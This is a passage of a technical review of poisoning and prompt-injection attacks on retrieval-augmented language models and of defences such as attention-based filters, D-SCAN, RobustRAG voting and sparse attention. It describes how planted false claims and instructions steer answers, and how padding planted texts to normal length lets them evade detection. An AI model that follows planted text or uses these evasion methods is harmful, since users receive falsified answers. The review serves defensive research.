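In the original collection, planted passages filled nearly the whole retrieved set, since most questions had only one honest passage with the right answer in the top five. The high success rates there came from models that saw little else. The rates fell sharply when the collection was expanded, partly because the added passages displaced planted ones from the retrieved set.

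The persuasiveness of each text also matters. After the moderate expansion, PoisonedRAG held slightly more places among the retrieved references than CorruptRAG but succeeded far less often. CorruptRAG's individual texts were more persuasive, which they had to be because the attack was designed around a single document.

PoisonedRAG's 62% on the original collection is also well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to different language model settings. The original experiments used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available.

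The CorruptRAG paper reports worse results for adding correct passages as a defence. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate fell from 69% to 14% for PoisonedRAG, but only from about 96% to 80% for CorruptRAG. The two papers have the same lead author, Baolei Zhang, so rivalry between groups can't explain the difference. The explanation may be whether the planted text remained in the retrieved set after the correct passages were added.

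Retrieving more passages from an unchanged collection did little to defend against attacks. In the original Natural Questions collection, most attacks stayed effective as the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. In the expanded collections, retrieving more passages brought in more planted ones but also more correct ones, and most attacks became no more effective. Operators who rely on the number of passages for protection therefore need more good passages on the subject in the collection.

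### False claims, instructions and refusals

The benchmark also compared seven defences. The table gives success rates for five of them against four kinds of attack, again with GPT-4o-mini on the original Natural Questions collection.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrased question | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims (PoisonedRAG) | 62% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
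| False claims (CorruptRAG, second version) | 88% | 83% | 62% | 69% | 26% | 4% |
| Planted instruction | 94% | 93% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 3% |
| Blocking by a planted text | 87% | 97% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 1% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG change how the model processes its references. They nearly eliminated this blocking attack and more than halved the success of planted instructions. They were much less effective against false claims, probably because a falsehood stated in ordinary prose looks like the evidence the system was built to use.

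The other two defences, which filtered passages by how predictable their wording was or by the length of their embeddings, had almost no effect on any of these attacks. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem across the literature. Many defences rely on planted text looking abnormal, while newer attacks use fluent text that fits the collection.

RobustRAG processes the passages separately and then combines the results. It was designed for cases where only a minority of the retrieved passages are adversarial. These attacks filled most of the retrieved set, so the table shows how RobustRAG performs outside those conditions.

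TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the system answers, did best by a wide margin. Its accuracy under these four attacks was between 68% and 74%, so it was not just refusing to answer. The benchmark paper still describes its protection as limited, but the reason is not clear from the figures for this one test set.

In the CorruptRAG paper, a language model that screened the texts caught planted instructions far more often than planted claims. It caught 95% of the instructions on Natural Questions and reduced their success rate to 6%. It caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts, which make claims, and these still succeeded for 92% to 94% of questions. It also wrongly flagged 20% of the clean texts.

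#### Differences between models

Zhang and colleagues ran all 13 attacks on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. They describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet as markedly more resistant than the others, but its advantage was mostly in ignoring planted instructions. These succeeded 65% of the time against Claude, compared with 94% against GPT-4o and 92% against GPT-4.1. The first version of CorruptRAG, which makes false claims, succeeded 85% of the time against both Claude and GPT-4o and 90% against GPT-4.1.

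Training a model to distrust instructions in retrieved text may therefore do little to make it doubt a plausible falsehood. The model can only recognise the falsehood if it has something to check it against, such as what it learned in training or an accurate reference.

The newest models named in these comparisons came out in 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times. Current models may be much better at spotting planted instructions, which developers can train them to do. It is less clear whether they do better against false claims about things they can't know. The percentages show only what worked on those models, in small systems that pasted five references into a prompt.

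#### Blocking

Blocking attacks varied more in success than attacks with a chosen answer. On the original Natural Questions collection, three methods that target questions known in advance made GPT-4o-mini refuse 59% to 87% of the time. Of three methods designed to block any question containing a trigger word, one succeeded for 99% of questions, one for 35% and one for none. The most successful assumed an attacker who knew both the collection and the retriever. Zhang and colleagues note that they reproduced the other two faithfully but got lower success rates than originally reported.

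All six methods dropped to 5% or less even after the moderate expansion of this collection. A refusal is hard to sustain when several retrieved passages clearly contain the answer.

### Rival attackers

If a question is worth manipulating, several attackers may target it at once. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of rival parties during an election. They simulated such contests with seven attack methods and questions from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. In each round, two or more attackers targeted the same question, each promoting a different wrong answer. They repeated the round with every possible assignment of answers to attackers, so that no attacker would benefit from being given an easier answer.

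| Attack | Success alone | Success against rivals | Retrieval score (F1) against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 0.996 |
| PoisonedRAG, with retriever access | 84% | 12% | 0.177 |
| PoisonedRAG, without retriever access | 74% | 8% | 0.103 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 0.160 |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% | 0.276 |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 1% | 0.008 |
| GARAG | 7% | 1% | 0.015 |

GASLITE and the stronger version of PoisonedRAG perform almost equally when each attacks alone, but they differ by 46 points when attacks compete. The retrieval scores show that GASLITE's texts kept their places in the retrieved set, which has a fixed size, while most of the others lost theirs, and this may explain the gap. A text that easily ranks above non-adversarial passages can still rank below another text optimised for the same question.

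Chen and colleagues also gave each method a strength $\theta$ using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from the results of their games. It estimates the probability that attacker i beats attacker j as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

GASLITE's strength was 1.69 and that of the stronger PoisonedRAG was 0.11, so GASLITE should win about 83% of their contests.

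Some attacks ranked differently in direct competition than they did alone. The weaker version of PoisonedRAG had a success rate 25 points higher than AdvDecoding's when each was used alone, but it lost to AdvDecoding when the two competed. A defender who prepares only for the attack with the highest published success rate could therefore overlook one that beats it in direct competition.

Competition between attackers does not necessarily protect the user. The success rates count only how often the system gives an attacker's own answer, so when one attacker fails, the system may be giving a rival's wrong answer instead. If several organised attackers targeted an election question, each could have a low success rate while the system still rarely answered correctly.

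### Other system designs

Most of these experiments used the simplest design, in which the results of one search go into one prompt. The 2025 benchmark tried the same attacks on six more elaborate systems and found that planted texts often worked there too. One exception was FLARE, which searches only when needed. It skipped retrieval for some questions, so the planted texts never reached the model. This protects only the questions that the model can answer from its parameters.

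Attacks were also less effective in multi-turn conversations. The system used the earlier conversation to rewrite each question before searching, and the new wording matched the planted texts less closely. Paraphrasing alone had little effect in the single-turn tests, so the protection probably came from larger changes in wording or meaning.

Agents that retrieve past solutions from memory and systems that retrieve image-text pairs both remained highly vulnerable. Attackers could attack the image-text systems by changing only the text, because these systems did not check closely whether the text matched the image.

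Some systems turn their documents into a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them, before anyone asks a question. The model then receives parts of the graph instead of the original passages. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this lowered the success of ordinary poisoning attacks by up to 80%. Planted instructions, for example, often name no entity or relation that the system could add to the graph. Chen and colleagues then designed an attack for such systems and report that it did much better, so the protection came partly from the ordinary attacks not being designed for graphs.

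### From test systems to public ones

The success rates above come from systems that researchers built for their experiments. Lu and colleagues state that they submitted no planted documents to any public search engine or commercial service. That was responsible, but it means such results don't show how often a planted web page changes a public assistant's answer.

A public system may be harder to attack. For a popular question, the web has many pages with the right answer, much like the benchmark's large expansion. A search engine can also account for who published a page, unlike the similarity scores in these experiments. And a false edit has to remain on the page until the system reads or copies it.

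Most of these advantages disappear for obscure questions. Questions about a small company, a local candidate or an event from this morning are likely to have only one or two reliable pages. This is closer to the benchmark's original collection, where most questions had a single honest passage with the answer in the retrieved set. When a public assistant repeats a false claim, this scarcity also makes the result harder to interpret, because the retriever may have found nothing better.

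The hidden instructions in research papers did not have to be retrieved. A reviewer who gives a paper to a model supplies the adversarial text directly, so the attack succeeds if the model follows it. The same applies to text planted in job applications, invoices, emails and other documents that people upload or forward themselves. A larger or better collection would not help against these attacks.

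## Detecting adversarial references from attention

A system can still try to detect planted text after it enters the prompt, before trusting the answer. Choudhary and colleagues propose doing this with attention weights. If nine of ten references point to the right answer but the model gives the answer in the tenth, the tenth must have had unusual influence on the output. They argue that this influence leaves a trace inside the model, so a planted passage that reads like ordinary prose could still stand out by how much attention it gets.

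Even if every successful attack concentrates attention on a few references, a detector based on that pattern also needs harmless retrieved sets not to produce it. The comparisons with removal also showed that attention is only a rough guide to influence, so experiments have to show how well it detects adversarial references.

### The stealth game

Choudhary and colleagues define stealth with a game between an attacker and a defender. For one question:

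1. A referee retrieves k references from the clean collection.
2. The attacker writes adversarial references, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of k, and the referee retrieves again with these in the collection.
3. The referee gives the defender the question and both retrieved sets, in random order.
4. The defender says which set is corrupted.

A defender who guesses wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is

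$$\text{Adv} = \left|\,P(\text{defender wins}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|$$

An attack is $\tau$-stealthy if no efficient defender has an advantage above $\tau$, and perfectly stealthy if $\tau$ is 0. Finding one efficient defender with an advantage above $\tau$ is enough to show that an attack isn't $\tau$-stealthy, but proving that it is would require ruling out all such defenders, including those nobody has thought of.

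The game is easier than the real task because a deployed system gets one retrieved set per question and has no clean version to compare it with. The system therefore needs a threshold for what counts as suspicious.

### The passage attention score

One test question asked how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Familia were complete. The right answer was 5, but a planted passage gave 3, and Llama 2 answered 3. A few tokens in the planted passage, including the "3", got more attention than many of the benign passages did in total.

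The normalised passage attention score turns this into one number per reference. The system averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, which gives one weight $A_{ij}$ from each answer token i to each input token j. For each passage, it adds up the weights on the $\alpha$ most-attended tokens. It then expresses each passage's sum as a percentage of the total for all k passages:

$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{l}\;\sum_{j \in \text{Top}_\alpha(z_t)} A_{ij}, \qquad \text{score}(z_t) = 100 \times \frac{s_t}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} s_m}$$

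Here $z_t$ is a passage and $l$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Choudhary and colleagues tried $\alpha = 5$, $\alpha = 10$ and a version that counts every token. Limiting the count to five or ten tokens stops a long passage from scoring high just because it has more tokens. Counting every token doesn't prevent this, and they recommend it only for passages of similar length.

The scores add up to 100%, so with ten references the average is 10%. In clean sets the scores were fairly even, though passages near the end of the prompt got slightly more attention.

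### The variance filter, step by step

The filter measures how uneven the scores are by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left(\text{score}(z_t) - \frac{100}{k}\right)^2$$

It works as follows.

1. Score the passages and reorder them by score, which reduces the effect of position.
2. Run the model on the reordered passages and compute the scores and their variance.
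3. If the variance is at or below a threshold $\delta$, keep all the remaining passages.
4. Otherwise, remove the passage with the highest score.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the variance is low enough or the filter has removed a fraction $\epsilon$ of the original set.

To choose $\delta$, Choudhary and colleagues measured the variance in clean retrieved sets with Llama 2 and took the mean plus one standard deviation. They used the resulting value, 26.2, for every model and test set.

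Suppose one of ten references has a score of 40% and the other nine have 6.7% each. The variance is

$$\frac{30^2 + 9 \times 3.33^2}{10} = 100$$

which is well above 26.2, so the filter removes the first reference. If all ten scores lie between 6% and 14%, the variance can't exceed 16, and the filter keeps everything. When one reference stands out and the rest are equal, the variance crosses the threshold at a score of about 25%. A reference can therefore get three times as much attention as each of the others without triggering a removal.

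The threshold is specific to sets of about ten references. With five references, the average score is 20% instead of about 10%, so the same relative differences between passages would produce four times the variance. An operator who changes the number of references should measure a new threshold.

In deployment, the operator also has to choose $\epsilon$ without knowing how many passages are adversarial. In the main experiments, $\epsilon$ was 0.1, so the filter could remove at most one of ten passages, and the attacker had planted exactly one.

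### When the filter removes an honest reference

Suppose nobody has attacked the system, only one of the ten references contains the answer, and the model attends to it. The scores could easily be the same as in the example above, 40% for the useful passage and 6.7% for each of the others. The filter would then remove the only passage with the right answer, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether a passage is true.

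A second correct passage helps but doesn't prevent the false alarm. If the two correct passages score 25% each and the other eight score 6.25% each, the variance is 56 and the filter removes one of the correct passages. The model can still answer from the other. But if $\epsilon$ were 0.2 and the remaining scores kept their proportions, the second correct passage would score 33% among the nine left. The variance would be about 62, and the filter would remove that passage too.

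Choudhary and colleagues state four assumptions that their method depends on:

- fewer than half of the retrieved references are adversarial, which is the minority assumption;
- the honest references agree on the right answer, and at least two of them support it;
- the defender can read attention weights, either from the deployed model or from an open model that stands in for it;
- the attack aims at the content of the answer, so the planted text contains words that state or strongly imply what the attacker wants.

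The second assumption often fails in small collections, as it did for most questions in the poisoning benchmark's original Natural Questions collection. The fourth excludes attacks that change an answer's style or extract private data, and nobody has shown how the filter performs against those.

### How well the filter worked

The experiments used RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, in both open and multiple-choice form, along with Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each set contributed 100 questions. For most tests, the ten references came from Google Search, and the researchers inserted one adversarial passage at a random position. They put it directly into the retrieved set, so the experiments did not test whether a search engine would have returned it. The attacks were one kind of planted instruction and four methods of writing false claims, including PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG.

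In the stealth game, the defender picked the retrieved set with the higher variance. It picked correctly 78% of the time on average across four open models, three test sets and two attacks, an advantage of 0.28. This average counts only attacks that had succeeded against the undefended model, where attention should be most concentrated. Results ranged from 41%, which is worse than guessing, to 99%.

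The table gives attack success rates on the open-answer version of RealtimeQA, with the filter counting every token.

| Model | Planted instruction, no filter | With filter | False claim (PoisonedRAG), no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.2% | 5.0% | 17.2% | 6.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6% | 2.4% | 23.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 2.8% | 29.4% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 7B | 49.6% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 8.6% |
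| GPT-4o | 33.4% | 7.0% | 26.6% | 9.2% |

Users of GPT-4o can't read its attention weights, so Mistral 7B scored the passages instead. The filter still worked, presumably because attention patterns are similar across models and both models attended to the same planted passage.

The filter also restored accuracy when a planted instruction had nearly taken over a model. Llama 2 answered 5.8% of questions correctly under that attack, and 60.2% with the filter. Against weak attacks, the filter could lower accuracy more than it lowered attack success. On Natural Questions with Google results, false claims succeeded against Llama 2 only 5.8% of the time. The filter reduced this to 3.6%, but accuracy also fell, from 56.8% to 51.8%.

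Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on average. It removed a passage from 24% of clean retrieved sets, ranging from 9% on multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 to 36% on Natural Questions. Choudhary and colleagues accept this because losing one honest passage out of ten rarely changes the answer. The loss matters more when few passages contain the answer. With passages from Wikipedia, the version of the filter that counts five tokens lowered Mistral's clean accuracy on Natural Questions from 59% to 43%, while the version that counts every token did not lower it.

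The attacks also succeeded much less often when the honest passages came from Google rather than Wikipedia. GPT-4o gave PoisonedRAG's answer to 5.2% of Natural Questions with Google passages and 34.6% with Wikipedia passages. CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions in its developers' own tests, but on only 2% to 12% against unfiltered GPT-4o with Google results. Google probably returned more passages with the right answer. The filter thus did best with Google results, where the attacks already succeeded less often. With the filter, attacks on Natural Questions still succeeded 4.8% of the time with Google results and 14.7% with Wikipedia, averaged over the models tested.

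The filter works less well when more passages are planted. When the researchers planted four of the ten passages, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on about a third of the multiple-choice questions, even with the filter set to remove up to four. Attackers who knew how the filter works succeeded up to 35% of the time.

All five models are now old, and most are small. Newer models may spread their attention differently over a prompt, so the threshold of 26.2 and the success rates would need to be measured again.

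### D-SCAN

*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of signal to flag a whole retrieved set. It first found that planted documents made Llama 3.1 8B more confident. The model gave its output tokens higher probabilities on average, and its answers varied less over ten attempts. A detector that looks for uncertainty caused by contradictory references would therefore miss these attacks.

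Attention differed in a more useful way. In clean sets the model spread its attention fairly evenly over the documents, while in poisoned sets it concentrated on the planted ones. Ren and colleagues call this attention collapse. To measure it, they add up the attention weights that a document gets from all the answer's tokens and divide by the document's length. They then convert the results into shares $w_1, \dots, w_K$ that add up to 1 and compute their entropy:

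$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \ln w_i$$

Entropy is highest when the shares are equal. For five documents with 0.2 each, it is 1.61. If two documents have 0.4 each and the other three have 0.067 each, it falls to 1.27. If one has 0.8 and the others have 0.05 each, it is 0.78.

Low entropy is ambiguous in the same way as high variance. Some questions require facts from two documents, and a model that correctly focuses its attention on those two can have the same entropy of 1.27 as a model that follows two planted documents.

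The D-SCAN detector combines document entropy with other measures, such as the variance and density of attention, over both documents and single tokens. A linear classifier learns a weight for each measure. Training it requires labelled examples of attacks, whereas the variance filter needs only clean sets to choose its threshold.

The tests used HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2Wiki, three sets of questions that each take several facts to answer. The system retrieved five Wikipedia documents per question. In the poisoned version of each set, documents generated by PoisonedRAG's method replaced two of the five.

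| Detector | 2Wiki (AUROC) | HotpotQA (AUROC) | MuSiQue (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| D-SCAN without document-level measures | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| D-SCAN without token-level measures | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, asked directly whether the set is poisoned | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

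D-SCAN did better than every other detector in the comparison, but much of its lead came from generating ten answers per question. With one answer, it was only 0.01 to 0.03 ahead of a small model that simply read the documents.

Ren and colleagues conclude that attention across documents is the main sign of an attack. But on HotpotQA, removing the token-level measures hurt performance more than removing the document-level ones, and on MuSiQue the difference was tiny.

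D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, though it did better on those that succeeded. An operator could use such warnings to find planted text before it misleads anyone. The test replaced two of five honest documents with false ones, which makes it fairly hard for the remaining three to counter them. The results may not carry over to a single planted document.

### What the test texts give away

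A detector can score well on a test because the planted texts differ from the clean ones in some trivial way. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, preprint, October 2026) argues that this explains much of the near-perfect detection in published work.

Two proposed checks require no detector. Containment is the share of planted texts that include the target question word for word. Length overlap is the share of planted texts whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean collection. A detector could succeed just by searching for the question if containment is 1, or by counting words if length overlap is 0.

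Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least 8 used planted texts that contained the question, and 5 others used texts that stood out by length or repetition. For 6, they couldn't tell from the published material whether the planted texts had these features. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the threshold the defence would actually use.

They also tested how much one such feature matters. PoisonedRAG's program puts the target question at the front of every planted passage. When they deleted only the question, the retriever still returned 93% of these passages. But the AUROC of a published filter called RAGuard (unrelated to the fact-checking benchmark of that name) fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and the share of planted passages it missed rose from 19% to 76%.

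The false claims planted in the D-SCAN and variance filter experiments almost never contained the question, so this shortcut can't explain how the detectors found them. The variance filter experiments also planted instructions, which did quote the question. Kumar and Sahaym measured the length and repetition of the false claims.

In D-SCAN's data, the clean passages were all 100 words long and the planted ones were 119 to 162. Word count alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.999, so it would almost certainly have beaten D-SCAN on the same test. In the variance filter's data, each planted false claim appeared twice in the same passage.

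Neither detector was run on texts without these features, so it is an inference that length or repetition helped them, and the size of any effect is still unknown. D-SCAN's document measure divides by length, which removes the most obvious advantage of a long text. But its classifier also has token-level measures, and longer documents spread attention over more tokens, so it could have learned something about length from those. It can't have fully used the difference in length, though, because its AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93 is well below 0.999.

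Choudhary and colleagues' figures partly show whether the variance filter relies on length and repetition. Their planted instructions were about as long as the honest passages or shorter, and the defender identified 81% of those sets when it counted every token and 86% when it counted only the top five. The filter evidently didn't need extra length to detect them, though the quoted question may have helped. The false claims were about twice as long as the honest passages, at roughly 390 characters compared with 192. The defender identified 82% of these sets when it counted every token, but only 67% when it counted the top five. All these percentages are averages over four models and three test sets. The drop is consistent with length and repetition helping the filter detect false claims, although counting only the top five tokens may also miss some real signal.

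Choudhary and colleagues also tested a simpler method on the same data, which removed whichever passage a second search model, ColBERTv2, ranked as most relevant to the question. For GPT-4o on RealtimeQA, this lowered the success of PoisonedRAG's false claims to 10.6%, compared with 9.2% for the attention filter, and the success of planted instructions to 1.0%, compared with 7.0%. The instructions quoted the question, which made them easy for this method to find. The attention filter did better in all nine comparisons on another type of false claim, so it detects something that relevance ranking misses. But many of these planted passages could have been found without using attention.

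The missing experiment is to run both detectors on planted texts that are the same length as the clean ones and contain no repetition or copy of the question, then report the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

AUROC measures only whether planted passages score higher than harmless ones. Suppose a detector scores harmless passages between 0.01 and 0.05 and planted ones at 0.95, and flags anything above 0.5. It catches every attack. Then the attacker rewords the planted passages, and their scores drop to between 0.1 and 0.3. They still score higher than every harmless passage, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, but the detector misses them all because they score below 0.5.

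Kumar and Sahaym found nearly the same result with their own detector. It caught every planted text in a collection of medical abstracts. They then padded the planted texts to normal length with shuffled words from the clean collection. The AUROC was still 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of the planted texts at its existing threshold. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false positives would have reduced the misses to 32.1%.

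The detector had learned to treat short texts as suspicious, so padding made the planted ones look safe. When trained without text length as an input, it missed only 2.6%. A different type of classifier missed none, even with length as an input. The failure is therefore avoidable, but it can occur in a detector with an AUROC of 0.953.

The study used only 40 test questions in each of four collections. Its two checks also predicted the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence, so they are more useful for warning about a test set than for predicting how a particular detector will perform.

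This matters more for D-SCAN than for the variance filter. Ren and colleagues report AUROC and F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but no false-positive rate. Half of each test set was poisoned, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. Choudhary and colleagues fixed their threshold in advance and used it to measure false positives and attack success. But its false-positive rate ranged from 9% to 36% across settings, so an operator would need to check the threshold on their own clean data.

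### When attacks are rare

A test in which half the sets are poisoned also makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned sets and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a balanced test of 100,000 sets, it raises 45,000 true alarms and 2,500 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are true.

Now suppose that only one item in 1,000 is poisoned. Of 100,000 items, 100 are poisoned and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless items, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are true is

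$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

Both calculations use the same detector. At this rate of attack, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be true, which is far below the rate in any of the attention-based results.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to read every flagged item and finds 55 false alarms for each true one, they will soon start ignoring the detector. The variance filter only removes a passage, so most of its false alarms do little harm individually, but there are many of them.

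With GPT-4o on RealtimeQA, the filter lowered clean accuracy from 69.8% to 63.0% and the success rate of PoisonedRAG's false claims from 26.6% to 9.2%. If attackers targeted 1,000 out of a million questions, the filter would stop about 174 attacks from succeeding and lose about 68,000 right answers on the other questions, or roughly 390 for each attack prevented. These numbers are rough because the test had only 100 questions, but an operator would have to consider an attacker's answer hundreds of times worse than an ordinary failure to justify running the filter on every question.

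The tradeoff is better where attacks are common or especially harmful, such as when a model reviews papers or job applications written by people with a stake in the result. An operator can also keep the flagged passage in the prompt and run a removal test on it. A false alarm then adds a few extra runs of the model, and the right answer stays available.

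## Combining references so that a few cannot decide the answer

Unlike a detector, a system that limits how far any few references can move the answer doesn't need to identify the adversarial ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which does this by running the model on each reference separately and then combining the answers.

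### A vote among separate answers

Suppose a model has ten references for a multiple-choice question and answers it once from each reference alone. If seven answers name the right option, two name the same wrong option and one is "I don't know", the right option wins the vote 7 to 2.

An attacker who replaces one reference can change only the answer that the model gives from that reference. At worst, a right vote turns into a vote for the wrong option, and the count becomes 6 to 3. After two replacements it is 5 to 4, and the right option still wins. After three it is 4 to 5, and the right option loses. If the right option has c votes and its closest rival has w, the worst count after r replacements is c − r to w + r, so the right option is safe as long as

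$$c - w > 2r$$

In the example the lead is 5, which is more than 4 but less than 6.

This holds whatever the attacker writes, because a text processed in its own run gets only one vote. When several texts share a prompt, one text's influence on the answer is not limited in this way.

An attacker who can only add passages has less choice over which ones are removed, because each new passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one. Xiang and colleagues therefore count the votes of the passages that would remain, and require a lead larger than the number of planted passages. Suppose the three lowest-ranked passages in the example are the two wrong votes and the abstention. Three planted passages would push those out, and the right option would still win 7 to 3.

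#### Counting answers in free text

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG handles this in two ways.

The first method counts keywords. The system lists the keywords in each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and drops those below a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. For short answers, the threshold is the smaller of 3 and 0.2n, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". If all ten references produce an answer, a keyword has to appear in two of them, so a single planted passage can't introduce a new keyword. If five or fewer produce an answer, one appearance is enough, so a single planted passage can.

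The second method adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate runs and picks the token with the highest total. This resembles the averaging in the original RAG system, but every run counts equally, so an attacker can't give a passage more weight by making it more similar to the question. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the honest passages give "Everest" a total of 6.5 and "Fuji" a total of 1.5, two planted passages can shrink the lead from 5 to 3 but can't reverse it. For long answers, the system can also require a minimum lead and, if no token reaches it, use the model's prediction without references.

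#### Certified and measured results

Xiang and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of questions the model still answers correctly under every possible attack of a given size. They tested 100 questions from each set with ten Google results per question, one of them planted. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. Each of the last two columns gives accuracy first, then attack success rate.

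| Test set | System | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Planted instruction | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Ordinary prompt | 61% | None | 1% / 97% | 9% / 76% |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG, keywords | 64% | 34% | 64% / 12% | 64% / 11% |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG, probabilities | 61% | 31% | 59% / 5% | 60% / 3% |
| Natural Questions | Ordinary prompt | 57% | None | 2% / 93% | 33% / 38% |
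| Natural Questions | RobustRAG, keywords | 56% | 31% | 55% / 10% | 55% / 9% |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG, probabilities | 53% | 36% | 51% / 6% | 51% / 5% |

On Natural Questions, the keyword version answered 55% of questions correctly under both attacks, but the proof covers only 31% of all questions. A better attack might succeed on the other 24%. Certified accuracy was much higher on multiple-choice questions, where the system can count votes, at 69% for Llama 2 and 71% for Mistral 7B.

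Kumar and Sahaym report that the false claims in these tests repeated one fragment five to ten times, so the measured success rates may not carry over to more natural text. The certified figures avoid this problem because they cover any text an attacker could write.

Certified accuracy fell as the attacker controlled more passages, and reached zero when the attacker had planted five of the ten.

RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary prompt. Each run processes only one short passage, so using ten references doesn't take ten times as long.

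#### Questions that need several documents

The more serious problem, which RobustRAG shares with averaging, is that it can fail on questions that no single document answers. If one document names the university where Albert Einstein worked and another gives its city, the right city may get no votes. The keyword version can sometimes combine the two facts in its final step, but only if both keywords pass the threshold.

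Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones. The only measurement of how much accuracy RobustRAG loses on questions that need several passages comes from Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*. On HotpotQA, with planted passages in the collection, RobustRAG held the attack success rate to 1% but answered only 5% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for an undefended system without an attack. Munir and colleagues used a simplified version of RobustRAG at an aggressive setting and base no claim on the result, so the true loss is probably smaller.

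A compromise is to put a few references in each run. With groups of three, ten references make four runs, and the model can combine facts within a group. For Mistral on RealtimeQA, grouping removed a 7-point loss in accuracy that occurred when there was no attack. But one planted passage now spoils a quarter of the votes instead of a tenth, and certified accuracy falls.

### Blocking attention between documents

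Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, kept all the references in one prompt and changed which tokens can attend to which. Their method, sparse document attention (SDAG), stops the tokens of one document from attending to those of another. If $B_T$ is the instruction, $B_i$ is document i, and $B_C$ is the question and everything after it, then the token at position r may attend to the token at position c when $A_{r,c} = 1$:

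$$A_{r,c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le r \text{ and } \left(c \in B_T \text{ or } r \in B_C \text{ or } r, c \in B_i \text{ for some } i\right) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same mask applies in every layer and head, so a passage claiming that the Red Planet is Saturn and a passage about Mars cannot affect each other's vectors. The question and the answer can still attend to both passages, with no limit on the weight either one gets, so SDAG does not offer the kind of guarantee that RobustRAG does. SDAG needs no training, but the operator has to control the model's attention mask, which rules out models available only through a provider's interface.

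#### Results under attack

The main tests used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and inserted an adversarial document directly among the retrieved ones. On Natural Questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the embedding-based retriever E5, attacks succeeded 17% of the time when one of five documents was adversarial, compared with 41% under ordinary attention. Accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%, so many of the failed attacks still led to another wrong answer. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, attack success fell similarly, from 39% to 18%.

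The protection weakens as the attacker plants more documents. When three of the ten documents were planted, the attack still succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 55% under ordinary attention, and accuracy was 20% in both cases.

#### Why the mask helps

Dekel and colleagues argue that under ordinary attention, the adversarial document contaminates the vectors of the honest ones. To test this, they computed the honest documents' vectors under ordinary attention and under SDAG, then had the model answer from one honest document's vectors at a time. The first token of the right answer had an average probability of 0.049 with ordinary attention and 0.06 with SDAG, a small but statistically significant difference.

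This explanation must be incomplete. In a decoder-only model, a document can take in content only from earlier ones. The main tests put the planted document last, right before the question, so no content could pass from it to the honest documents, yet SDAG still helped. If the vector test used the same order, its small difference must come from honest documents affecting one another.

A further test varied the position of the planted document. SDAG lowered the attack's success rate from 42% to 28% when the planted document came first, where every honest document could otherwise draw on it, and from 45% to 27% when it came last. The figures for the last position differ from the 41% and 17% above, although the set-up appears to be the same. If the mask helps by preventing contamination, it should have helped more when the planted document came first, but the drop was smaller there. The mask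 also stops the planted document from drawing on the honest ones, which may also matter, but nobody has tested that separately.

#### Adversarial documents that resemble the honest ones

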